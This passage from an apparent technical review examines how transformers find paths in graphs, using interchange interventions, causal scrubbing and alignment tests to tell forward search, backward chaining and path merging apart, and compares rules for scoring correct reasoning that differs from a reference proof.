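Two-token prediction helps by extending the reachability table. When a training path to a goal will reach a node in two steps, training can raise the reachability score of every node with an edge to that node, including nodes the path doesn't visit. It can also give small positive weights to edges that don't exist. Zhong and colleagues found that the benefit of the extra reachability outweighed the harm from these false edges, but accuracy on problems of degree 3 or more stayed below 50%.

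A later paper by much the same group as *ALPINE* explains why the gaps persist. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the researchers assume that the prediction depends only on the goal t and the current node i. The best solution under supervised training is then to reproduce the frequencies in the data:

P(k | t, i) = N(t, i, k) / Σ N(t, i, k′)

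N counts how often node k came next for a given goal and current node, and the sum runs over all possible next nodes k′. If a combination of goal and current node never appears in training, every prediction for it gives the same loss, so training does not favor the correct one.

Reinforcement learning can close these gaps because the model tries out new paths. The researchers used Q-learning, rewarding the model for reaching the goal and penalising it for using edges that don't exist. Each update passes value from a node to the one before it, so information about which nodes lead to the goal spreads backward during training, not during a forward pass. They prove that the score for a next node converges to 1 if it is adjacent to the current node and can reach the goal, 0 if it meets only one of these conditions, and −1 if it meets neither. Convergence requires the model to keep trying every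 combination of goal, current node and next node. Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers rewarded only complete valid paths.

Even complete tables apply to only one graph. If someone swapped two of its edges, the model would keep giving the old answers until it was retrained. With ordinary training, the method also fails on the original graph whenever the answer requires joining paths that never appeared together.

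### Memorised graphs with a useful geometry

Ordinary training doesn't always leave these gaps. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* reports that transformers can find unseen paths in a memorised path-star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. The models trained on every edge individually, in both directions, and on complete problems for some of the arms. Given the last node of an arm that appeared in no complete problem, they predicted the arm's first node with up to 100% accuracy. They could do this even when the path-finding examples trained them to predict only that first node, which models fail to learn when the graph is in the prompt.

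The paper attributes this to the positions of the node vectors. Nodes on the same arm end up close together, so the model can pick the path's first node by choosing the one whose vector is most similar to the goal's. This replaces a search of up to ten steps with one comparison. The same arrangement appeared in models trained only on individual edges, which suggests that it doesn't depend on practice at finding paths.

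In its simplest form, the model scores two nodes by the dot product of their vectors, Φ(u) · Φ(v), which reflects how close they are in the graph. The paper calls this kind of memory approximate, in contrast to a precise table of edges. Closeness works well in the path-star graph because the arms meet only at the centre, so the first node nearest the goal is also the one on the correct path. But the dot product is the same in both directions, so on its own it can't distinguish a node that leads to the goal from one that the goal leads to. Closeness is a less reliable guide in the random directed graphs of *ALPINE*, where paths overlap and edges run one way.

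## Experiments that tell the procedures apart

Changing the graph so that the correct answer changes shows whether a model only counts children. It doesn't distinguish forward search, backward chaining and path merging, because all three switch to the new answer. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to examine the model's intermediate steps.

### Predictions for the ten-node tree

Here is the example tree again, with root A, goal H and correct first step B:

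```
A --> B --> D --> G --> H   (goal)
|     |
|     +---> E
|
+---> C --> F --> I --> J
```

The table below gives predictions derived from idealised versions of each procedure, not experimental results. In every version, layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal to the last position. Forward search and backward chaining store their progress at the last position and advance one edge per layer from layer 2 on. Path merging stores a set of reachable nodes at each node's position. This set has radius 1 after layer 1, and each later layer doubles the radius. The degree heuristic moves to the child with the most children.

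| Test | Forward search | Backward chaining | Path merging | Degree heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes a probe should find | At the last position: B, C after layer 2; D, E, F after 3; G, I after 4; H, J after 5 | At the last position: H after layer 1; G after 2; D after 3; B after 4 | At A: B, C after layer 1; D, E, F after 2; the rest after 3. Other positions fill up too | Only how many children B and C have |
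| Greatest distance with L layers | L − 1 | L − 1 | 2^(L−1) | No limit, and no guarantee at any distance |
| Goal changes from H to J | Answer C; the search reaches the same nodes as before | Answer C; the last position now collects J, I, F, C | Answer C; the stored sets stay the same | Answer still B |
| D→G disappears | Last position first differs after layer 4, where G is missing | Last position first differs after layer 3, where D is missing | B's set lacks G after layer 2 and H after layer 3 | Answer still B |
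| F→G replaces D→G | Answer C | Answer C | Answer C | Answer still B |
| Layer 3's output comes from a second tree (drawn below) | Answer B | Answer C | Answer B | Answer B |

For the first row, a probe that only detects H at the last position can't distinguish the three search procedures, because that position holds a copy of the goal, H, under all of them. To test for forward search, the probe has to detect that the search has reached H through B.

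Depth distinguishes merging from forward search and backward chaining, but it can't distinguish those two from each other. The way the limits grow is more reliable than their exact values. A model may need an extra layer to choose its answer, which lowers every limit, and some forms of merging triple the distance instead of doubling it.

Changing the goal distinguishes forward search from backward search. A forward search from A visits the same nodes whichever leaf is the goal and uses the goal only to select the right label, while a backward search visits different nodes when the goal changes. In a model with a causal mask, this difference can appear only at the goal token or later tokens.

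Removing D→G separates forward search from backward chaining by timing. The edge is third from the root and second from the goal, so forward search needs it one layer later than backward chaining does. Removing G→H would widen the gap to three layers, because backward chaining uses that edge in layer 2 and forward search uses it in layer 5. Removing either edge leaves no path to H, so replacing D→G with F→G is a cleaner test. The path then runs through C, but H is still four edges from A, and B still has two children and C one.

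Researchers have run some form of each test, though none of the studies discussed so far ran all of them on one model:

- **Decoding by layer and position.** Brinkmann and colleagues probed for edges, the goal, stored subpaths and children. They tested the main climb by causal scrubbing instead.
- **Distance and depth.** Ye, Fu and colleagues compared networks of two and three layers on connectivity, and the limits they found fit merging. Vompa and Tammet varied depth much more widely, but on rules with several premises.
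- **Changing the goal.** Hong and colleagues changed only the queried variable in prompts for Gemma and Mistral.
- **Changing an edge.** Maltoni and Ferrara removed edges from trees, but only to see whether a model could tell that the path was gone. When Saparov and colleagues replaced node numbers to see which attention operations responded, they froze the attention weights in the layers below, so that the test measured the effect on one layer at a time.
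- **Patching in an intermediate result.** Brinkmann and colleagues did this with both attention heads and register tokens.

### Swapping one variable

The last row of the table is an example of an interchange intervention. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) based a general method on this kind of intervention in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The experimenter writes down an algorithm that might explain the network, matches each of the algorithm's variables with a place in the network, and swaps activations to see whether the network responds as the algorithm would.

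Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result in a particular location, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, researchers can take the activation at that location during a run on (4, 5, 6) and insert it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This prediction is demanding because neither input gives 12 by itself.

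In general, for a variable V of the algorithm and a location L in the network, the test is whether

Algorithm(x, with V taken from x′) = Network(x, with L taken from x′)

If this holds for all pairs of inputs, and for every variable and combination of variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the network's detail but responds to interventions in the same way. Unlike causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be equivalent, this method lets the experimenter swap activations that should differ and predict the new answer.

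For backward chaining, the variables are the nodes on the climb. With goal g, they are

n₀ = g, and nₖ₊₁ = parent(nₖ)

On the ten-node tree, n₂ is D. Counting the goal as the first node, D is the third node from the goal, and counting the root as the first, it is also the third node from the root. A second tree can separate the two descriptions:

```
A --> B --> D --> F --> I --> H   (goal)
|     |
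|     +---> E
|
+---> C --> J --> G
```

The third node from the root is still D, but the third from the goal is now F. We can run the model on this tree, save the layer 3 attention head's output at the last position, and insert it at the same point in a run on the original tree. If the head writes the third node from the root, it supplies D as before, and the answer stays B. If it writes the third node from the goal, it supplies F. The next layer then retrieves F's parent in the original tree, which is C, and the model should answer C.

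The correct first step is B in both trees, so an answer of C can't come from carrying over the second tree's answer. The other procedures all predict B, even if the experimenter swaps layer 3's output at every position, matching positions by node. Forward search receives D and E with the label B, then reaches H through D. Path merging still finds H in B's set and not in C's. The degree heuristic finds two children under B and one under C in either tree.

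The reverse test exchanges B and C in the original tree, so that H lies below C. D is still the third node from the goal, so a backward chainer should still answer B after layer 3's output is swapped in. A forward search would receive D with the label C and answer C, as would path merging. This pair of swaps therefore identifies backward chaining, but the tests of depth are needed to distinguish forward search from path merging.

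A real model may not switch its answer completely. The six-layer tree model also has a look-ahead rule that favours B because B has two children, regardless of the output of the head in layer 3. The logit difference between C and B would show a partial effect.

### Counting successful swaps

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it as a graded measure of abstraction, since real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap.

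The figure depends on which swaps the experimenter includes. Suppose the algorithm predicts a new answer in only one of every five swaps, and the model is otherwise always correct. An activation with no influence on the output would then score 80%, much as an idle head could pass the scrubbing test on the tree model. To prevent this, Geiger and colleagues require that some swaps in a successful group change the algorithm's output.

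They applied the method to a language task with deeply nested logic, in which the model has to judge how a sentence like "every baker eats no bread" relates to another. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right. The researchers took 1,000 examples the model had answered correctly, swapped activations between all pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap worked in both directions. For most of the variables they tested, the groups were sizable. The groups were much smaller for an older type of network that scored 46%.

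In the same study, probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few. A similar gap is likely in a path-finding transformer, where a node's name may be readable at many positions that the answer doesn't depend on. Perfect accuracy on the task also doesn't show that a network follows the proposed procedure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that always answers correctly but fails some of the swaps under the proposed alignment.

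That paper also deals with variables that aren't stored in particular neurons. The vector at the last position of the tree model may hold H, G and D at once, each spread over many of its 128 numbers. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the vector, after which some of the new coordinates should hold only D. The experimenter swaps just those coordinates and rotates the vector back. This makes it possible to swap a single node, but the experimenter has to train the rotation, which can introduce errors.

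### When two algorithms pass the same test

A successful set of swaps shows that a network behaves like one algorithm, but another algorithm might pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

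There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found perfect alignments for both in the same network, 159 in all. They also looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

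Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of alignments, up to about four operations.

Many of these explanations differ only in where they locate the algorithm in the model. That matters little for deciding whether the model chains forward or backward, because two alignments that both describe backward chaining lead to the same conclusion. The problem is serious when different algorithms fit perfectly.

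XOR may exaggerate how often this happens. Apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so few swaps could tell two algorithms apart. A 16-node tree can take an enormous number of forms, and swaps on which forward and backward chaining disagree are easy to construct, as the example shows. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate it. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

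They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, two explanations that do this equally well may both be acceptable. For path-finding, whether two explanations do equally well depends on which cases the predictions cover. Forward and backward chaining predict the same answers on ordinary trees, but different failures after damage to an early layer.

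### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Learning the alignment creates a further problem, because an unrestricted map between network and algorithm can make any algorithm fit any network that solves the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, under the main assumptions that every layer preserves all the information in the input, that every output can be obtained from every layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

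This is roughly because a sufficiently powerful map can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose someone claims that the tree model already represents D after layer 1. At that point, the model's positions together contain all the edges and the goal. A powerful map could compute from these that D is two edges above H and label the result "the model's representation of D". After a swap, it could likewise produce whatever activation leads to the required answer. The test would succeed even though the model hadn't yet taken a step. The predictions for the ten-node tree depend on when each node becomes available, so such a map would remove the evidence that separates the procedures.

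This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible, non-linear map, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task of comparing pairs of vectors, random networks reached over 80%.

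The non-linear map also erased differences between layers. The intermediate results of the comparison task were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first when the map was linear, but manipulation appeared nearly perfect in every layer when it was non-linear.

### Two procedures in one network

Both problems so far concern a network that uses one procedure, but a network may also use several. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an early and well-known example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58.

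Some networks used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, as one does to find the time three hours after ten o'clock. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and checks which slice it falls in. Both give the right answer, but they assign different scores to a candidate c for the sum of a and b:

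Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is near zero when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. As with the tree, the two procedures give the same answer but can be told apart, because only a Pizza network should be less confident about such pairs. After the researchers isolated a single circle in a network without ordinary attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

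The Pizza network ran several imperfect copies of its algorithm in parallel, on circles with different spacing. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues also found networks with more complicated solutions, and showed that small changes to the design could switch a network from one algorithm to the other.

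A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This account and the earlier one can both be right, since they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Forward search, backward chaining and merging would likewise count as one algorithm if we described them only as using the edges to find the branch that leads to the goal, so a claim about direction has to include the intermediate nodes.

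The six-layer tree model itself uses a mixture of procedures. Backward chaining explains it very well up to a certain path length, but an average over all trees would make that explanation look mediocre. Reporting the swaps separately for each path length avoids this. When the boundary isn't known beforehand, Geiger and colleagues' search for the largest group of mutually consistent examples could help find it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and describes one network with a combination of algorithms.

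### Restrictions, controls and unseen graphs

The simplest way to fix an overly flexible alignment is to train less of it. The scrubbing test on the tree model used no trained map, so its result could not come from a map that had learned the task itself.

Where a map is necessary, researchers usually restrict it to a rotation or another linear function. Sutter and colleagues found that, in a language model with 410 million parameters, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training, whereas a large non-linear map succeeded from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned some of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and recommend deciding case by case.

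If swaps succeed in an untrained network, their success must come from the alignment. Checking that a test can also tell two correct procedures apart requires networks whose procedures are known. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) offers a way to make such networks by including swaps in training and rewarding the network for responding as a chosen algorithm would. One could train one network to chain forward and another to chain backward, then see whether a test identifies each correctly before using it on a third. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is, so it might even be possible to compare a trained model directly with these reference networks.

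Testing an alignment on unseen data can reveal whether it has only memorised its examples. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training. For graphs, one could train the alignment on some node numbers, path lengths and tree shapes, and test it on others. A map that has learned where the model stores the third node from the goal should still work when the path is longer or the forks are in different places. Saparov and colleagues didn't use a learned map, but their analysis passed a similar test when they found path merging on a kind of graph that the model hadn't seen in training.

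None of these remedies guarantees a unique explanation. They are most useful when researchers test rival hypotheses on the same swaps. Backward chaining might predict the output after 95% of swaps, but forward search could do equally well if both procedures make the same prediction for most of them. The informative swaps are those where the predictions differ, such as the swap of F for D, for which one procedure predicts C and the others predict B.

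## Scoring a correct procedure that differs from the reference tree

If such experiments establish that a model chains backward from the goal, an evaluator still has to decide how to score it. The reference reasoning tree runs from A through B, D and G to H, and the model finds these nodes in the opposite order. A rule that rewards the reference order penalises this correct search. Rules that ignore the order, accept several procedures or score only the answers can give it full marks.

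### Five scoring rules

Under the strictest rule, the model gets full marks only if it uses exactly the edges of the reference tree and takes them in order of height. A looser version compares only the sets of edges.

The evaluator can also list correct procedures to accept before the test, whether or not they match the reference tree. For each input, the evaluator works out which edges each accepted procedure would use and when, compares the model with each one, and keeps the best match.

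Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions measure how closely the model matches one named algorithm. To measure accuracy on shifted graphs, the evaluator changes the goal or rearranges the edges and checks whether the model still answers correctly, without examining its internals.

Published scores don't always fit these categories. In the MechanisticProbe study by Hou and colleagues, S_P1 compares sets of statements, but S_P2 measures only whether attention distinguishes the heights, so a backward chainer could get a perfect score on S_P2.

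### The ten-node tree under each rule

The numbers below are illustrative and describe idealised procedures on the ten-node tree, not trained models. The tree has nine edges, four of which (A→B, B→D, D→G and G→H) form the reference path to H.

To compare sets of edges, we can use F1 again:

F1 = 2 · (edges read that lie on the path) / (edges read + edges on the path)

For the order, take every pair of path edges that the procedure reads at different times. If s pairs come in the reference order and r pairs in the reverse order, the correlation is

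order = (s − r) / (s + r)

This is +1 for the reference order and −1 for its exact reverse.

| Procedure | Edges read | On the path | Edge F1 | Order | First step for goal H | First step for goal J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward search | 9 | 4 | 0.62 | +1 | B | C |
| Backward chaining | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | −1 | B | C |
| Path merging | 9 | 4 | 0.62 | undefined | B | C |
| Degree heuristic | 5 | 2 | 0.44 | +1 | B | B (wrong) |

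Backward chaining reads only the edges on the path, but in the reverse of the reference order. Path merging reads all nine edges, so its F1 is 8/13. It reads them all at the same time, so there are no pairs to order and the correlation is undefined (0/0). The degree heuristic reads the two edges that leave A and the three that leave B or C. Only A→B and B→D are on the path, but it reads those two in the reference order.

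An order-only score therefore ranks the shortcut above backward chaining, by +1 to −1. If the goal changes to J, backward chaining correctly switches its answer to C, while the heuristic still answers B, which is now wrong. The heuristic still scores +1 because it reads the same five edges as before, including two that now lie on the correct path (A→C and C→F), and it reads those two in the right order.

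Edge F1 ranks the heuristic last, but it also gives forward search only 0.62, even though the reference order is that of a forward derivation. This penalty grows with the size of the graph. In a full binary tree ten levels deep, a forward search reads 2,046 edges to find a path of ten edges, so its F1 is about 0.01. Every procedure in the table would fail the strictest rule unless the evaluator first removed the edges that forward search explored but that are not on the path.

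These scores also depend on what counts as reading an edge. In the table, an edge counts as read only when the search uses it to reach a new node or extend a set. In the six-layer tree model, layer 1 joins the two ends of every edge before the climb begins. If that counted as reading, backward chaining would also read nine edges.

### Counting only the edges that affect the answer

A fairer version of edge F1 counts an edge only if changing it changes the output. We can test this by moving each edge's target, with everything below it, to the other branch. For example, C→D replaces B→D, F→G replaces D→G, and C→E replaces B→E. (The two edges that leave A need slightly different treatment. C→B replaces A→B, and B→C replaces A→C.)

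The correct first step changes from B to C in four of the nine cases, those where the moved edge is on the reference path. If the network has enough layers, all three search procedures change their answers in exactly these cases, so each gets an F1 of 1.0. The degree heuristic changes its answer when A→B, B→D or B→E moves. Two of those three edges are on the path, so its F1 is 4/7 (about 0.57).

This measure no longer penalises path merging for reading the C branch. But it also can't distinguish the three searches, since any procedure that always answers correctly scores 1.0. It tests much the same thing as accuracy on shifted graphs.

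The heuristic is still right on six of these nine altered trees (67%). It fails only when G→H, D→G or B→E moves. The choice of shifts matters as much as the choice of swaps in a causal test. An evaluator who altered only the C branch would find no errors.

### Comparing with several procedures

Suppose the evaluator accepts forward search, backward chaining and path merging. A model that uses backward chaining or path merging then matches the trace for its own procedure perfectly, in both edges and order.

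However, the degree heuristic also scores higher against forward search. Its F1 rises from 0.44 against the reference path alone to 10/14, or about 0.71, because forward search reads all five of the heuristic's edges. The order matches too, because the heuristic reads the edges below A and then those below B and C, as a forward search does. Its trace looks like that of a forward search that stops after two levels, although the heuristic uses the edges to count children and forward search uses them to look for H.

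Causal agreement can reveal that difference because it tests how the model uses intermediate results. But it can also reject a correct procedure. In the swap that supplies F instead of D, only backward chaining predicts the answer C, so a correct forward search fails if the named algorithm is backward chaining. The test still compares the model with a single reference, now an algorithm instead of a tree, and the evaluator would have to repeat it for each accepted procedure.

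### Written proofs that differ from the reference

Researchers who score written proofs have dealt with a similar problem. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) collected 1,840 trees that show how answers to school science questions follow from simpler facts. Annotators typically began with the facts and worked towards the answer. For automatic scoring, the researchers counted only the annotated tree and its valid reorderings as correct. They describe this as an approximation and restricted the input sentences to make other valid trees unlikely.

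Models still produced valid trees that differed from the annotated ones. For example, an annotated tree may combine three facts in one step, while a model combines two of them first and then adds the third. The model's tree is valid and uses the right facts, but its F1 for steps is 0. Ignoring the order of steps didn't solve this, because the same facts can also be grouped into different steps. When the researchers rated 50 trees on the easiest version of the task, they accepted 58%, while automatic scoring gave about 36%. With only 50 trees, the 58% could be off by about 14 percentage points, which is less than the gap of roughly 22 points.

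One remedy is to list every valid proof, as *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) did for the small theories that Hou and colleagues later used. Some of the deepest questions have more than 3,000 proofs. A model's proof counts as correct if it exactly matches any proof on the list. On questions of depth 5, their model gave the right answer 99.3% of the time and a matching proof 86.4% of the time. Since the list is meant to be complete, valid proofs missing from it should not explain this gap.

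Complete lists become unmanageable on larger problems, where a derivation can take any number of detours. The benchmark *HOLogicBench* (2026) therefore uses a set of minimal sufficient derivations, which leave out unnecessary steps. Its 1,379 cases still average 192 reasoning paths each. On a tree, a list like this wouldn't show the direction of the search, because it would contain only the one path from root to goal, which all three searches find.

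The evaluator can also check whether each step is valid, without comparing the proof to a list. *LogicGraph* (2026) contains 900 problems with at least two valid derivations each, and a third of the problems have eight or more. Its scoring method translates a model's written steps into formal logic, and an automated prover then checks each step and the whole proof. This method can accept a valid proof that nobody anticipated, but a translation error could make a correct proof fail.

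### Valid steps outside the reference proof

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, worked out in more detail how a step can depart from a reference proof. In one of their problems, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The model has to judge whether Fae is not herbivorous, and writes out its reasoning first. The researchers translated each sentence into logic and labelled it in three ways:

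- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by the kind of inference that the reference proofs use. It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule of logic.
- **Atomicity.** An atomic step applies a rule once. A model that goes straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" has skipped "Fae is a carnivore".
- **Utility.** A step is misleading if it starts from the reference proof but leads away from it. "Fae is a mammal" follows from the facts, but doesn't help to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

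"Every cat is not herbivorous" is a broadly valid step because it combines two rules before applying either to Fae. This is a written counterpart of path merging. In the ten-node tree, deriving C from A would be a misleading step when the goal is H. A forward search that recorded everything it explored would include several such steps.

Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if an unbroken chain of acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion, even if the text contained bad steps elsewhere. They compared four standards for what made a step acceptable. The strictest allowed only the kinds of steps used in the reference proof, and the other three also allowed skipped steps, combined rules, or both.

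They ran 48 experiments of 400 problems each on GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Accuracy on the final true-or-false answer correlated poorly with the strict standard and best with the most lenient one, so they concluded that the lenient standard was the most appropriate measure of reasoning ability. But they had turned to proofs because a model can guess the answer without reasoning, so close agreement with answer accuracy doesn't show that a standard measures reasoning. The better argument for leniency is that skipped steps and combined rules are logically valid.

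The utility label still depends on the reference proof. This causes no trouble in their dataset because each problem has only one proof. If a problem had two, the step where the second proof diverged from the reference would be labeled misleading.

### Treating the reference as a guide

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) uses a language model as the grader and gives it the reference solution as a guide. Under its prompt, the grader must put mathematical validity first and may not deduct points merely for reordering steps, using different lemmas or taking a correct shortcut, unless the problem forbids them. A step in a proof that differs from the reference earns the points for the checkpoint that plays the same logical role.

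*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses a very similar prompt, which describes the reference as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity". A grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also states that other valid solutions may exist. An evaluator would have to test whether a grader follows such instructions, using correct proofs that take an unusual route.

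Checkpoints can lower the score of a correct alternative proof even when the grader is fair, because the proof may not need some of them. *PACE* (2026) gives each task between 6 and 17 checkpoints, with weights that add up to 100, and its grader scores these separately from whether the submission proves the theorem. A proof can therefore skip some checkpoints and still count as complete.

*STORM-BORN* (2025) has the grader score correctness, completeness and similarity to the reference proof, each from 0 to 2. A correct proof by a completely different method could get 2, 2 and 0. These scores are informative when kept separate, but adding them would give the proof four points out of six, with two points lost only because its method differs from the reference.

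The reference can also contain mistakes. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) checks human-written derivations by testing whether each step follows from the statements cited in its support. A derivation can reach the right conclusion even though some of its steps fail this test. A step that fails may still follow from premises the annotator forgot to cite, so a second check uses all the original premises. An evaluator who skipped these checks could penalise a model for failing to copy an annotator's error.

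### What a written proof leaves out

These methods score the text a model writes. The six-layer tree model works up the tree from H and then writes A→B→D→G→H. Any of these methods would give that answer full marks, but the text doesn't show the direction of the search.

Tafjord and colleagues came close to testing how much this matters. One version of their model writes the answer and then the whole proof in a single output, so the proof might be a justification that the model adds afterwards. Another version derives one new statement at a time. A program adds each statement to the theory and runs the model again until nothing new follows, then assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

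In the second version, the proof reflects the sequence of derivations because the program forces the model to chain forward, though what happens within each step remains hidden. Yet Tafjord and colleagues report almost identical scores for the two versions in their comparison with earlier work. A score for matching a valid proof evidently doesn't show whether the proof describes how the model reached its answer.

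### Following the explanation or reasoning correctly

A strict reference is appropriate for checking whether the model reasons the way its overseer expects or its written explanation describes. In the earlier example about Erin, suppose a model writes that she is cold, therefore rough, and so white. An overseer might want to check the middle statement, or correct it and see the conclusion change. This works if the model derives that Erin is rough and then uses that result. If the model has already combined the two rules, it can go directly from cold to white, and correcting the middle statement may have no effect.

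Both models would pass if many procedures were accepted, which would not help this overseer. For this overseer, the reference should be the explanation the model gave or the procedure the overseer relies on. If a model's explanation is that it started from the goal and worked back, a forward derivation is the wrong standard for judging whether that explanation is true.

An evaluator testing whether a model reasons correctly has no reason to require one search order, since all three searches depend on the edges that make the answer right. Hou and colleagues asked this kind of question, whether models reason or recall, so a low score against their single reference tree isn't evidence of recall.

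A single reference is easy to apply, and two evaluators who use it will get the same result. Dalvi and colleagues accepted their approximation because automatic evaluation required it. They also reported how many valid trees it rejected, so readers can judge the size of the error.

### Can a wide set let anything pass?

The usual objection to accepting many procedures is that almost any model will resemble one of them. Results from Méloux and colleagues give this objection some support, since some of their networks fitted more than one algorithm perfectly.

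Accepting more procedures makes it more likely that an unrelated trace will match one by chance. If such a trace has a 5% chance of matching each procedure, independently of the others, its chance of matching at least one is about 14% with three accepted procedures and about 64% with 20.

Fixing the set of accepted procedures before examining the model prevents the evaluator from adding whatever procedure the model turns out to use. The set also needs a condition for admission, and a reasonable one is that a procedure must give a correct answer on every graph within a stated range. Backward chaining and path merging meet this condition up to the distance that the network's depth allows. The degree heuristic fails it at any distance where the model has to search. The spectral method also fails it, because it can pick the wrong edge even on a small graph.

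A rule for judging each step can define the set without listing complete traces. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues accept any next node on a path to the goal and, when their models continue a depth-first search, any move that a valid search could make. Such a rule can cover a huge number of traces and still exclude wrong ones.

The evaluator can penalise the size of the set by scoring an untrained network against the same set. The evaluator then rescales the model's average best match, as Hou and colleagues did with their scores, so that the untrained network's result counts as 0 and a perfect match as 1. In an invented example, a model scores 0.80 against one procedure and an untrained network scores 0.20, which gives an adjusted score of 0.75. If adding 19 more procedures raises the model's score to 0.92 and the untrained network's to 0.80, the adjusted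 score falls to 0.60, because the additions made the set easier to match without explaining much more about the model.

The evaluator should also choose the best-matching procedure for each range of distances, not for each input. Otherwise a model could match forward search on one graph and backward chaining on the next by luck, and appear to use a correct procedure every time. Choosing by range still allows for a real change of procedure at a particular distance, such as the six-layer tree model's change on paths longer than five edges.

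The degree heuristic, whose best match is 0.71, would be a harder control than an untrained network, which doesn't resemble a shortcut learned in training. If a trained model matches an accepted procedure no better than a known shortcut does, the comparison hasn't shown that the model uses the procedure.

A hypothesis can also pass too easily by stating only what the model outputs and no intermediate steps, which makes it trivially faithful but empty. Reporting the share of inputs explained addresses this problem. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how much it explains, so it counts the inputs for which a hypothesis specifies some internal structure at a given level of faithfulness. In experiments on arithmetic and Boolean logic with the smallest GPT-2 model, combining several algorithms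 explained more inputs at every level. An accepted set can be scored the same way, with some inputs assigned to backward chaining, some to merging, and some left unexplained.

### What to report

No single number covers all of this, so it makes sense to report five things: whether the answers are valid, which procedure the model appears to use, how much of its behaviour that procedure covers, over what distances, and what remains unexplained. For two of the models discussed earlier, the report might look like this:

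| | Six-layer tree model | Path-merging model trained on look-aheads up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 99.7% on unseen trees from the same generator | At least 96% at every look-ahead up to 20; nearly perfect on two other kinds of graph |
| Procedure | Backward chaining, tested by causal scrubbing | Path merging, traced through attention operations |
| Coverage | Close to 100% of performance within the range below | 92% to 99% of inputs, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network |
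| Range of distances | Up to 5 edges; the longest paths have 15 | Look-aheads from 1 to 19 |
| Remainder | Longer paths, where stored subpaths and a one-step look-ahead contribute in unknown proportions | 1% to 8% of inputs, and any heuristics that operate alongside merging |

A high score on unseen examples isn't enough. For the tree model, unseen trees have the same numbering bias as the training trees because they come from the same generator (see the model's validity entry). Maltoni and Ferrara's replication without the bias is reassuring, and measuring accuracy on trees with rearranged edges would be a further check.

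Brinkmann and colleagues report coverage as a share of performance, while Saparov and colleagues report it as a share of inputs. A model with 95% coverage by one measure may have much less by the other, so the report should name the measure.

An evaluator also needs coverage alongside validity, preferably for the same inputs, to know how often a correct procedure produced a correct answer. For the model trained on naïve graphs, that share can't have been much above 26% at a look-ahead of 5, even though path merging "explained" 88% of the inputs.

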